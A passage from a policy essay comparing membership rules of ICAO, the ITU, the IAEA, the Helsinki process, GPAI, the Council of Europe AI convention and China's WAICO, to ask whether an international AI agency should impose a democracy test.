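A secret ballot doesn't show why the voters chose as they did. The war was almost certainly the reason for most of them. Russia's form of government can't have been, because the same Assembly elected China in the first group and Egypt and Saudi Arabia in the second (ICAO, 2022). Russia also remained a member of ICAO, still bound by the duties of membership. In May 2025, in a case brought by Australia and the Netherlands, the Council found it responsible under the Chicago Convention for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014.

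### Taiwan and the meaning of "any state"

A rule that admits any state does not settle what counts as a state. The Republic of China, whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949, ratified the Chicago Convention in 1946, gave notice of withdrawal in 1950 and ratified again in 1953, according to treaty notes published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. In October 1971 the General Assembly transferred China's UN seat to the government in Beijing, and the UN agencies followed. Taiwan has been a multiparty democracy since the 1990s and its controllers manage busy airspace between Japan and Southeast Asia, but it still has no seat at ICAO. The ICAO Council's president invited a delegation to the 2013 Assembly as guests, under the name "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan received no invitation in 2016, after it had elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

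Taiwan could pass almost any political, human-rights or technical test that an AI agency might set. It also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. An agency that copied the UN system's membership rule would begin without the government best placed to report where new chips are going.

The IAEA stopped treating Taiwan as a member in 1971, but its inspectors have continued to check nuclear material there under agreements that also involve the United States. An AI agency could make a similar arrangement with Taiwan's chip industry if Beijing tolerated it.

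### The wider pattern

Christina Davis had found that American allies joined the OECD sooner than comparable countries. For *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), she gathered the membership rules of more than three hundred international organisations and tested statistically which states joined. Geopolitical alignment, such as military alliances and similar foreign policies, made membership more likely and could matter more than whether an applicant's policies suited the organisation's work. She found club-like selection even in organisations that claim to be universal or deal with one narrow subject.

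The finding that political alignment influences membership fits Spain's return in 1950 and Taiwan's exclusion since 1971. But almost every recognised state belongs to ICAO and the ITU, so alignment can't explain much about who is in them. It matters more in agencies like these for disputed governments and for elections to the governing bodies. The finding also weakens one argument for a political criterion, because if members favour their friends whatever the charter requires, a democracy clause may mostly help them justify doing so.

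### What open membership has bought, and its price

The main benefit of open membership is access. IAEA inspectors work in Vietnam, Cuba and Belarus, whose governments would never have let in a delegation to examine their elections. ICAO audits whether each government has the laws and regulators to apply ICAO's safety standards. According to the Carnegie Endowment, ICAO publishes the results of safety audits but shares those of security audits only among members. An AI agency could divide its findings similarly, since a published report on how to break a model's safeguards would help criminals.

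ICAO can also penalize technical failures. Under Articles 87 and 88 of the convention, members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling, and the Assembly must suspend the vote of a state in default. ICAO has sometimes confronted authoritarian members as well. After Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight in 2021 and arrested an opposition journalist who was on board, ICAO's investigators concluded that the bomb threat used to justify the diversion was deliberately false.

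ICAO and the IAEA both leave large gaps in oversight. ICAO audits governments, not airlines, so an AI agency built on the same plan would learn whether China had a regulator but not what was happening inside Chinese laboratories. The IAEA does inspect facilities, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including China and the United States, from full safeguards. They accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect a country like Norway thoroughly, but in the two leading AI powers it could inspect only the facilities they offered.

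The drawback of open membership is that authoritarian governments help write the rules, and the ITU is the usual example. China's Houlin Zhao led it from 2015 to 2022. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring, and that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. The same year Huawei proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, called New IP, which critics feared would make it easier for governments to control what people do online.

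It is less clear how much damage this has done. ITU standards are voluntary, and New IP stalled after European and American opposition. When Russia, China and several Arab states sought more government control of the internet at an ITU conference in 2012, 89 states signed the resulting treaty, but the United States and most of Europe refused. In 2022 the members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, over a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. Democracies have lost the most influence in the technical working groups, where companies that send engineers to every meeting tend to get their drafts adopted. A democracy test would solve that problem by removing the Chinese engineers, but sending more engineers from democracies would also help and would have far fewer drawbacks.

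### Which AI tasks resemble air navigation

Governments that agree on little else can run ICAO together because they all want safe international flights. A country whose air traffic controllers used their own radio procedures would endanger its passengers and lose foreign flights, so it has good reason to follow the common standard even when nobody is checking.

Some AI tasks resemble the work of these agencies, and a political criterion for joining would only reduce the number of countries taking part. Governments will need a common format for reporting serious incidents, and a way for an AI agent acting for a company in one country to prove its identity to a bank in another. They also share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists and thieves.

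A limit on the size of training runs is closer to nuclear safeguards. The American and Chinese governments might each want the other to respect the limit while being tempted to exceed it themselves, because a secret violation could bring a military or commercial advantage. The agency would therefore need inspectors with access to the data centres of its most powerful members, a right the IAEA has never had over those countries' nuclear facilities. Requiring governments to accept such inspections would be a demanding condition, but a technical rather than a political one.

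Members would disagree about the purpose of a standard on surveillance or censorship. One government would say that a face-recognition system that reliably picks out a protester in a crowd works well, while another would call it an abuse. An open agency in which every government had a vote might well produce a standard that made such systems more accurate but did not cover when the police may use them.

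The Carnegie Endowment doubts that near-universal treaty bodies suit a period of rivalry between the democratic West and authoritarian China and Russia. It expects AI standards to develop in parallel in UN settings and in smaller coalitions of like-minded states, with universal agreements tending towards the weakest terms that every state will accept. That seems right for surveillance but less convincing for incident reports or the identity of AI agents, because ICAO and the ITU set common standards throughout the Cold War. Drafters who want China in the agency would do better to leave surveillance standards out of its remit and let a smaller group of states write them.

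## The Helsinki Final Act: security and human rights in one agreement

Thirty-five states negotiated at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) from 1973 to 1975. Western diplomats insisted on putting human rights into the same document as the security promises that the Soviet Union wanted. The leaders signed that document, the Helsinki Final Act, on 1 August 1975. Political scientists call this approach issue linkage, joining separate subjects in one bargain so that each side gets something it wants. Another way to get an authoritarian government to sign an agreement is to leave human rights out of it.

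### What each side wanted

The Soviet Union first proposed a European security conference in 1954. No peace treaty had settled Germany's borders after the Second World War, and Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war frontiers as permanent. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, also made peace in Europe central to his standing at home. The historian Michael Cotey Morgan quotes him as saying, "If Helsinki is held, then I can die," in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXI-21* (2020). The roundtable contains reviews of Morgan's book on the conference and his reply.

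Western European governments wanted people and information to cross the Iron Curtain more easily. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had a low opinion of the conference, but they mostly let the Europeans push for their demands.

The negotiators sorted the proposals into "baskets". The first contained ten principles for relations between states and modest military measures, and the second dealt with trade, science and the environment. In the third, governments undertook to look favourably on requests to visit relatives abroad or marry a foreigner, to make foreign newspapers easier to buy and to improve conditions for foreign journalists. Every decision needed the consent of all thirty-five states, so Western delegates could hold up the language on borders until they were satisfied with the third basket. They were also in no hurry, while Brezhnev wanted a quick result.

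Textbooks usually describe the outcome as a swap of borders for rights. In Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords*, for example, the communist leaders are pleased that the West has accepted their frontiers and agree to a long list of rights. Morgan rejects this account in *The Final Act* (2018) because the Soviet Union did not get what it asked for on borders. Principle III made frontiers "inviolable", which barred states from seizing each other's territory. But Principle I allowed states to change their frontiers peacefully and by agreement, which left room for Germany to reunite.

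Two of the other principles are in tension. Under Principle VI of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975), states must refrain from "any intervention, direct or indirect" in one another's internal affairs. Under Principle VII, they "will respect human rights and fundamental freedoms" and they confirm "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". The *Final Act* treats all ten principles as equally important and states that governments should interpret each in light of the others.

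A Soviet diplomat could therefore answer any complaint about a jailed dissident by citing Principle VI. LeBlanc (2002), in a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, recalls that most observers expected that answer to prevail. In Morgan's view, Brezhnev and his colleagues took a calculated risk in conceding point after point, because they thought sovereignty would protect them and planned to carry out only the parts of the agreement that suited them.

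### Who could take part

States did not have to be democracies to join the conference. The participants accepted the principles "irrespective of their political, economic or social systems". They included the Soviet Union, six of its allies, and Spain, which was still under Franco. Albania chose not to take part.

Governments thus committed to human rights as participants and did not have to pass a human-rights test before joining. The commitment was also soft, because the participants stated that the Final Act was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty, and they created no court or penalties. They did promise to meet again, starting in Belgrade in 1977, for a "thorough exchange of views" on how each of them was carrying out the text.

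The participating states also had no way to remove a government that broke its commitments. In 1992 they agreed that they could act against an offender without its consent if all the other states agreed, and they soon used this rule to suspend Yugoslavia. Russia has kept its seat in the CSCE's successor, the OSCE, since invading Ukraine in 2022, and it can count on Belarus to block a suspension.

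### From a printed text to a review meeting

The Final Act had little effect by itself, and its influence depended on a succession of people who took the text more seriously than Brezhnev had intended.

The first link was the publication of the Final Act. Each government had promised to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible, and the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, *Pravda*, printed it in full. Soviet citizens could now read there that their government had confirmed they were entitled to act on their rights.

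In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov gathered a small group in the Moscow apartment of Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, to record Soviet violations of the Final Act. The Moscow Helsinki Group tried to post its reports to the governments that had signed the agreement. The authorities intercepted the letters, so the group asked foreign journalists to pass the reports on, as group member Lyudmila Alexeyeva recalled in The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1976 the Moscow Helsinki Group Was Founded* (2025). Similar groups soon formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia.

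Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, understood the method. In a secret memo of November 1976, translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *Goals of Helsinki Groups* (2018), he told the party leadership that the group wanted to cast doubt on Soviet sincerity about the Final Act, above all the third basket. He wrote that it was counting on Western opinion and not seeking support among the Soviet people. He reported that Orlov had urged an American diplomat to have the United States use the group's material at the Belgrade meeting.

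In Czechoslovakia, more than 240 people signed a declaration called Charter 77 in January 1977. The playwright Václav Havel was one of its first spokesmen. The signatories asked the government to keep commitments it had already made. They cited the Final Act and two UN human-rights covenants that the government had ratified and printed in its official collection of laws, and they listed the ways it was breaking them. The authorities responded with interrogations and dismissals from work, and later with prison sentences. But because the government had published the texts itself, it could not easily call them foreign propaganda.

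In 1976 the US Congress then set up a commission to monitor compliance in the communist countries, over the objections of the State Department and the White House. Helsinki Watch, a private organisation in New York, followed in 1978 and later became Human Rights Watch. These bodies depended on the dissidents, who knew about abuses that Western governments could not otherwise discover. Bloed (2023), who helped to found the Dutch committee, describes in *Book Review Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* how the groups became a "36th player" beside the thirty-five states.

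The review meetings gave diplomats a regular occasion to use this material. In Belgrade, in 1977 and 1978, Western delegates raised the broken promises, but the Soviet side refused to engage, and the closing document did not mention human rights. The Madrid meeting lasted from 1980 to 1983 and ended in another bargain linking security and human rights. The Soviet Union got the conference on military security it wanted, and the West got separate meetings of experts on human rights and human contacts.

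### The repression

Soviet leaders did not intend to tolerate the monitors. In December 1975, months before Orlov founded his group, Andropov reported to the Politburo that the country held 860 political prisoners and that the KGB had given "prophylactic treatment", meaning official warnings, to 63,108 people in four years. He concluded that the arrests would have to continue despite foreign attention, according to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016).

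Andropov and Rudenko (1977) informed the leadership that by early January 1977 investigators were searching the homes of the group's members for papers bound for the West. The KGB arrested Orlov the next month, and in 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in labour camps and five in exile. The review meetings did little to restrain the police. Time's *Soviet Union Killing the Spirit of Helsinki* reported that Jewish emigration had fallen from a monthly average of 4,275 in 1979 to 1,625 in 1980, and that the police arrested a prominent Jewish activist as the Madrid meeting opened.

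By September 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still free and active. That month prosecutors charged one of them, Sofia Kalistratova, a 75-year-old retired lawyer, using more than a hundred of the group's own reports as their main evidence. The three then announced in a last statement, number 195, that the group was ceasing its work "under pressure from the authorities" (reproduced in A Chronicle of Current Events, *MHG 195, Sept '82 (65.20)*, 2021). Three years later the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had effectively repressed open human-rights activity.

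### How much the Final Act mattered

Seven years after the Moscow group disbanded, the Berlin Wall came down. Scholars still disagree about how far the Final Act contributed.

Thomas (2001) makes the boldest case in *The Helsinki Effect*, arguing that the human-rights norms of 1975 contributed directly to the end of communism by changing the agenda between East and West and giving scattered opponents a common platform. Snyder (2011), in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, gives more weight to the network of activists, which she credits with influencing governments on both sides. In her account, Western leaders raised the cases of individual prisoners at summits partly because the activists had made it hard not to.

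The timing makes it hard to credit the Final Act with the changes that followed. Ten years after it was signed, the monitors were in camps, in exile or silent. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and he went on to free hundreds of political prisoners and let Eastern European states go their own way. Vladislav Zubok, who introduces the H-Diplo roundtable, calls Gorbachev's leadership "the strangest accident in Soviet history" and blames his badly designed reforms for the Soviet collapse. Gottfried Niedhart, a German historian, points to the weak Soviet economy and the cost of the empire. He also asks whether the Final Act ever shaped the thinking of Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania or Erich Honecker in East Germany. The question is a good one because both men signed the same text as Brezhnev and neither became a reformer.

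Morgan stands between the two camps. He concedes that Gorbachev could have ignored the Final Act and might have followed the same policies without it. But Gorbachev did use it in arguments with his colleagues, telling the Politburo, for example, that the third basket obliged the Soviet Union to stop jamming Western radio. Morgan also thinks that concentrating on human rights misses much of the Final Act's importance, because its rules on borders and alliances became the basis for the 1990 settlement, when Germany reunited by agreement.

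East Germany shows how hard it is to separate the Final Act's influence from other causes. In 1984 its government approved tens of thousands of applications to emigrate, and Morgan lists this among the cases in which a communist government felt compelled to honour the Final Act. But West German banks, with Bonn's backing, had lent East Germany nearly two billion marks in 1983 and 1984, and the loans probably mattered at least as much as the agreement.

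There is good evidence that the Final Act put human rights on the diplomatic agenda and kept them there, but much weaker evidence that it brought down any government. It seems to have worked most like the EU's pressure on Slovakia, by helping people inside the country who already wanted change. In the Soviet Union, those people were dissidents whom the state could imprison, but from 1985 they also included the general secretary, Mikhail Gorbachev.

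That shift was visible at the third review meeting, held in Vienna from 1986 to 1989, where the Soviet delegation unexpectedly offered to host a human-rights conference in Moscow. Snyder sees the activists' influence in this offer, but Bloed, who followed the talks closely, thinks she may overrate it, since Soviet officials were also courting the activists to win Western support. The United States withheld its agreement until the Soviet Union had released more prisoners and stopped the jamming. The participants also created the Vienna Mechanism, under which any state could ask another about a particular human-rights case and was entitled to a reply. At the Moscow conference in 1991, the participating states declared that human-rights commitments were not exclusively an internal affair. This settled, at least on paper, the conflict between Principles VI and VII that Brezhnev had relied on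 in 1975.

### Inspections at Stockholm

The military side of the Final Act began as modestly as the human-rights side. States had to give 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. They could invite foreign observers if they wished, but nobody had a right to check whether they complied.

The security conference agreed on in Madrid opened in Stockholm in January 1984 with the same thirty-five states. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its own soil for most of the conference but accepted them in the late summer of 1986. That September, the participants adopted the *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the document the first arms control agreement since the SALT II treaty of 1979.

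States now had to announce exercises of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks six weeks ahead. Any participant that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other state had to say yes. The procedure ran as follows:

- The inspecting state names an area and gives its reasons. A dispute about the reasons can't delay the visit.
- The receiving state replies within 24 hours and lets up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request.
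- The inspectors have 48 hours in the area, on the ground or in the air, with their own cameras, maps and binoculars.
- They send their report to every participating state.

No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. A state could keep inspectors out of sensitive installations, but it had to keep the closed areas as small as possible. The conference chair also recorded an understanding that states would not use their alliances to get around the system, presumably because a country's allies could otherwise use up its yearly quota with harmless inspections.

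Although the document, like the Final Act, was politically binding and not a treaty, it worked. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and the Soviet Union soon accepted far more intrusive inspections under its missile treaty with the United States.

The participants reaffirmed human rights in the Stockholm document but did not make inspections depend on them. When the Soviet delegation accepted the rules, Sakharov was still in internal exile in the closed city of Gorky, and Gorbachev did not let him return to Moscow until December. If Western governments had insisted on his release first, they might have waited longer for inspections, or they might have got both his release and the inspections. But the case doesn't prove that other secretive governments would accept such inspections. Morgan notes that Gorbachev had to overrule the chief of his general staff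 to make the army comply with the CSCE's military measures, and a more cautious leader might have listened to the general.

If an AI agency kept inspections separate from rights in this way, it would have a milder option than taking away a repressive member's vote. If that member broke a promise about surveillance, the other members could raise it at the next review meeting.

### A Helsinki bargain with Beijing

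A similar bargain over AI would have to offer China something it wanted as much as Brezhnev wanted his conference. The obvious candidate is relief from American controls on advanced chips, but this would be a far larger concession for the West than recognising frontiers was, because the chips would also strengthen China's developers and police. Western governments gave up little in 1975 by promising not to move Europe's borders by force, since none of them planned to do so.

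Recognition would be a closer parallel to Helsinki. Chinese diplomats have long argued that each country should govern AI according to its own conditions, and that others should not form exclusive blocs against it. Democracies would give up little by accepting a carefully worded version of the first idea, since they can't write China's domestic AI rules anyway. China might also value assurances about American AI. If its leaders feared an American company would reach superintelligence first, a right to inspect American data centres could matter more to them than any declaration.

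In return, the other members could ask for commitments as modest as those in the third basket, which dealt with visas and newspapers rather than elections. For example, every member might agree to publish its rules on police use of facial recognition, and to tell people when an automated system has stopped them from travelling and how to appeal. Members could also agree to let AI researchers attend conferences abroad, and to print the whole agreement in their main newspapers, as the Soviet Union did with the Final Act.

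Linkage favours the side that is less eager for an agreement, however, and in 1975 the more eager side was the Soviet dictatorship. The positions might well be reversed for AI. If democratic governments came to believe that an AI race without verification was dangerous, they would press for inspectors in China, and Chinese negotiators could wait as Western diplomats did in Geneva. Washington might not ask for rights commitments at all, in which case the Europeans would probably have to press for them again.

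The Chinese Communist Party has studied the Soviet collapse for decades, and a 2013 party directive known as Document No. 9 listed "universal values" and civil society among the ideas that officials must resist. In 1998 China signed the covenant on civil and political rights, which Charter 77 had relied on, but has never ratified it. In 2008 several hundred Chinese citizens signed Charter 08, which they modelled on Charter 77. The police detained Liu Xiaobo, one of its main authors, before it was published, whereas Orlov's group had managed to work for six years. A court sentenced Liu to eleven years in prison, and he died in custody in 2017.

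Zubok adds a reason that has less to do with fear. Brezhnev and the Soviet elite thought of themselves as Europeans and wanted a place among the European powers, while China's leaders have always resisted the idea of legitimacy that came out of Helsinki. A government that doesn't want the West's approval won't concede much to get it. Monitoring is also much harder in China today than it was in Moscow in 1976, because the state can search private messages automatically and block foreign news sites.

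China would not necessarily reject every mention of rights. It signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which lists the protection of human rights among the issues that AI raises. It would probably sign similar words again for the same reason that Brezhnev did, which is that they seem to require nothing of the signatory. It would fight the kinds of clauses that gave the words of 1975 some force, such as the duty to publish, the individual's right to act and the regular meetings at which other governments could ask about named prisoners. Under a rule of consensus, it could keep all of them out of the agreement.

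The drafters could start by asking for these clauses and see what Beijing wanted in exchange. If Beijing refused to admit inspectors unless they dropped the clauses, they should probably drop them, because vague promises on rights with no review would be worth much less than access to the data centres. A government more worried about surveillance than about dangerous training runs would reasonably insist on the clauses.

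## The Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe convention: AI bodies founded on shared values

At Helsinki, Western governments had to bargain for human-rights language with states that disliked it. For AI, some governments have tried to start with countries that already claim to agree about rights. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a forum for research and policy advice that is now part of the OECD. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. The founders of both tied AI to human rights and democracy in writing, but the requirements for countries that join are very different.

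### How countries join GPAI

GPAI began as an idea within the G7. Fourteen countries, including the United States, India and Singapore, launched it with the EU in June 2020. In their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders promised to support AI that is consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD's Recommendation on AI.

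The 2019 Recommendation, better known as the OECD AI Principles, has five principles for trustworthy AI, covering subjects such as transparency, safety and accountability, and five more for national policy. Under one principle, those who build and use AI should respect human rights and democratic values. But a government's agreement to this is weak evidence of how it rules. In June 2019 the G20 leaders, including those of China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, endorsed principles based on the OECD text.

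GPAI's members therefore wanted a way to judge applicants by more than their promises. GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021) suggests several measures, including Freedom House's scores, two democracy indices and an index of AI surveillance. It also asks applicants to describe their policies on "digital surveillance, online content restrictions, access to public services" in no more than 150 words. It sets no passing score on any index. In March 2021, the month GPAI approved these tools, Freedom House downgraded India to "Partly Free", and V-Dem, a Sweden-based project whose data GPAI had listed, reclassified it as an "electoral autocracy". India was already a member, so it did not have to apply.

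Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), ministers decided on each application, and if anyone objected, a two-thirds majority was enough to approve it. The same majority could expel a member after a review of whether it was acting consistently with the OECD's values. GPAI could therefore continue to check members' conduct after admission, which many organisations cannot do, although membership carried no legally binding obligations.

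The rules changed because GPAI needed a new arrangement for hosting its secretariat. The OECD hosted it under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023, and the members failed to agree on a replacement. A working group then proposed either moving the secretariat elsewhere or merging GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI (GPAI, 2024). The members chose the merger, which took effect in July 2024. All OECD and GPAI countries now take part as equals, and a new member needs the consensus of the rest.

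The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists three conditions that a new member must "meet and sustain", besides paying €20,000 a year:

- It adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI.
- It takes a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad.
- It can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute.

The second condition is a loose human-rights criterion. Members could use it to question an applicant's police surveillance, but they are not required to. Since the merged body decides by consensus, a member could presumably block its own expulsion.

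### Who got in, and what they do

Before the merger, GPAI had 29 members, including the EU, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The merger raised the total to 44 countries and the EU. The 16 OECD countries that joined this way, including Hungary, did not have to go through GPAI's application process.

In February 2026 GPAI admitted Malta and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that holds no national elections. A government agency, the Saudi Data and AI Authority, is leading its accession, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). Under the consensus rule, any existing member could have blocked Saudi Arabia's admission. In its 2025 report Freedom House rated Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, another member, "Not Free". It rated Hungary, India, Serbia and Singapore, also members, "Partly Free".

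It is hard to define "shared democratic values" in a way that includes Saudi Arabia but excludes China. This may be why the GPAI (2026) statement welcoming the two new members refers only to "shared values". Saudi Arabia is also a close partner of the United States and a keen buyer of American AI chips, so its admission fits Davis's finding that geopolitical alignment often matters more than the official criteria.

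The members risked little by admitting it. GPAI's experts write reports and build tools, and its 2022 terms excluded national defence and the development of high-level norms from its work. Its recent projects include a database of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and a study of AI in farming. It also works on a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. Some of this is useful, and an inspection agency would want good data on computing capacity. But GPAI has no secrets to protect and no rules to enforce, so a repressive member can do little more than embarrass it.

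### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its members must ratify the European Convention on Human Rights, and people can take them to the court in Strasbourg for violating it. The AI convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

Under the Council of Europe's treaty (2024), each party must keep its public authorities' use of AI consistent with its human-rights obligations. It must also take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. A one-party state could not honestly accept that second duty, so it works rather like a political criterion for joining, even though it applies only after a state has joined.

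The most concrete duties concern people affected by an AI system. For example, if a welfare office turns down someone's claim for a disability benefit after using AI to help decide, the government must make sure that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision and has an authority to complain to. These duties apply when the system can significantly affect human rights. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems and, where appropriate, require testing before release.

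The parties to the convention did not ban any use of AI. In the preamble they oppose "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", but under Article 16 each government decides whether some uses need a ban. A party that wanted its police to scan every face in a railway station could conclude that no ban was necessary.

### Security services, laboratories and companies

The convention does not fully cover much of the AI activity that worries people. Article 3 excludes national defence. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions.

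Campaigners objected to national-security limits of this kind during the drafting. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) notes that the Council wants its relations with outside countries to rest on democratic constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Convention has no blanket exemption for security, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. European intelligence services' use of AI will still be subject to that court, so the AI convention's exemption makes the most difference for countries such as the United States, Japan and Israel, which are not subject to an international human-rights court.

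Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore be of little help to an agency that wanted to inspect a frontier training run, even if every country with a large AI industry ratified it.

Governments must also address the risks that private companies create, either by applying the convention's main duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". During the negotiations, the United States wanted the convention to cover companies only where a government opted in, and the final text is a compromise. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the declarations made so far. Norway and the EU will apply the main duties to companies, the EU mostly through its existing AI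 Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. A government may change its declaration at any time.

### Who may sign

The convention is open for signature by the 46 members of the Council of Europe, the EU and eleven non-members that helped draft it, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Argentina. Any other state needs an invitation, which the Council can issue only after the convention enters into force.

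According to the Council of Europe (2025), the procedure normally starts with a letter from the applicant's foreign minister. The Council's secretariat consults all member states, and the Committee of Ministers, on which they sit, examines the request. Every party to the convention must agree before the committee can invite the applicant. In the preamble, the parties speak of extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values", but did not define those values or choose an index to measure them.

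A state can therefore sign without an invitation only if it belongs to the Council or helped to write the text. Azerbaijan, which Ilham Aliyev has ruled since he succeeded his father in 2003, is a member and may sign at any time. India, South Korea and Brazil did not take part in the drafting, so they would have to wait for an invitation, as would China. Russia would too, because the Council expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Six months later it also left the human-rights convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). The OECD had likewise acted against Russia only after an attack on Ukraine.

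### Monitoring and ratification

Government representatives will meet as a Conference of the Parties to review how the convention is working. Each government must report within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must empower an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The Conference can make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose fines.

The convention has one tool against parties that abandon the shared values. If the Council of Europe expels a state for serious violations of human rights or the rule of law, the Conference may restrict that state's participation in the Conference's work. It may take similar measures against a non-European party if the Council breaks off relations with that party on comparable grounds. The state would remain bound by the treaty, much as South Africa stayed in the ITU after it was excluded from meetings.

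None of these arrangements is in place yet, because the convention is not in force. By 23 October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months, so it cannot enter into force before February 2027. The United States signed under President Joe Biden but has not ratified.

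Georgia signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, a few months after its government passed the "foreign influence" law that put its EU candidacy at risk. Signing was an easy way to look European, and it did not commit the government to repealing any law.

### What the emphasis on values achieved

There is little evidence so far that either body's entry rules have turned away a country that wanted to join. No country can yet realistically expect an invitation to the convention if it applies for one. GPAI's 2022 rules let unsuccessful applicants try again, but its membership page lists only the countries it admitted, so refusals could easily go unnoticed. The rules may also discourage countries from applying. China, for example, has no obvious reason to apply to a body where either the United States or Japan could veto its application.

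The claim that shared values made stronger rules possible is more convincing for the convention than for GPAI. The Council's committee began drafting in 2022, and the Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General, defended the convention by saying the world needed a legal standard backed by states on several continents with the same values. The UN, with its much wider membership, has not begun to negotiate a binding treaty on AI in general. The right to contest an automated decision would be a real gain for a country with no AI law of its own, such as Armenia or Moldova. Because the convention is a framework, the parties can also add stricter agreements later.

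On surveillance, however, an open organisation adopted firmer language than the convention's. In 2021 China and the other members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. The recommendation is not binding, and China's police continued their surveillance much as before, so the convention's vaguer duties might still achieve more if enough states ratify it.

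SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* blames the convention's loopholes on the need to satisfy many nations. That seems right, and most of those nations were democracies. They agreed about elections and courts but disagreed about whether to regulate companies and how far to restrain their own intelligence services. A political criterion for joining would not have removed those disagreements, because nearly all the governments that had them would have met it.

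The convention might still spread, as two of the Council's earlier treaties did. Its 1981 data-protection convention took four years to enter into force and now has parties on several continents. Its 2001 cybercrime convention has more than seventy parties, including the United States. But Russia never joined the cybercrime convention, even while it belonged to the Council, and neither did China. Russia proposed a UN treaty on cybercrime, with China's support, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, although human-rights groups warned that its safeguards were too weak.

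## WAICO and Pax Silica: AI groupings with no democracy test

China has gone further on AI than it did on cybercrime by founding its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. The United States leads a separate grouping, Pax Silica, whose members cooperate on the minerals, chips and data centres that AI depends on. Both include elected governments, alongside one-party states in WAICO and hereditary monarchies in Pax Silica. The two groupings differ much less in their members' political systems than in how countries join and what the leading power expects of them afterwards.

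### WAICO from proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference, together with a thirteen-point plan for governing AI. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, says the proposal gave little logistical or administrative detail. By June 2026, Chinese officials were preparing to set up the organisation and said all parties were welcome, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

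Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with António Guterres attending. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its global governance. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

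Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that nine more countries had signed by mid-August. Eight of them signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Some sent a minister and others used their ambassador or chargé d'affaires in China, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). There is no sign that the first 29 had to approve the newcomers, and China counts all 38 as founding members.

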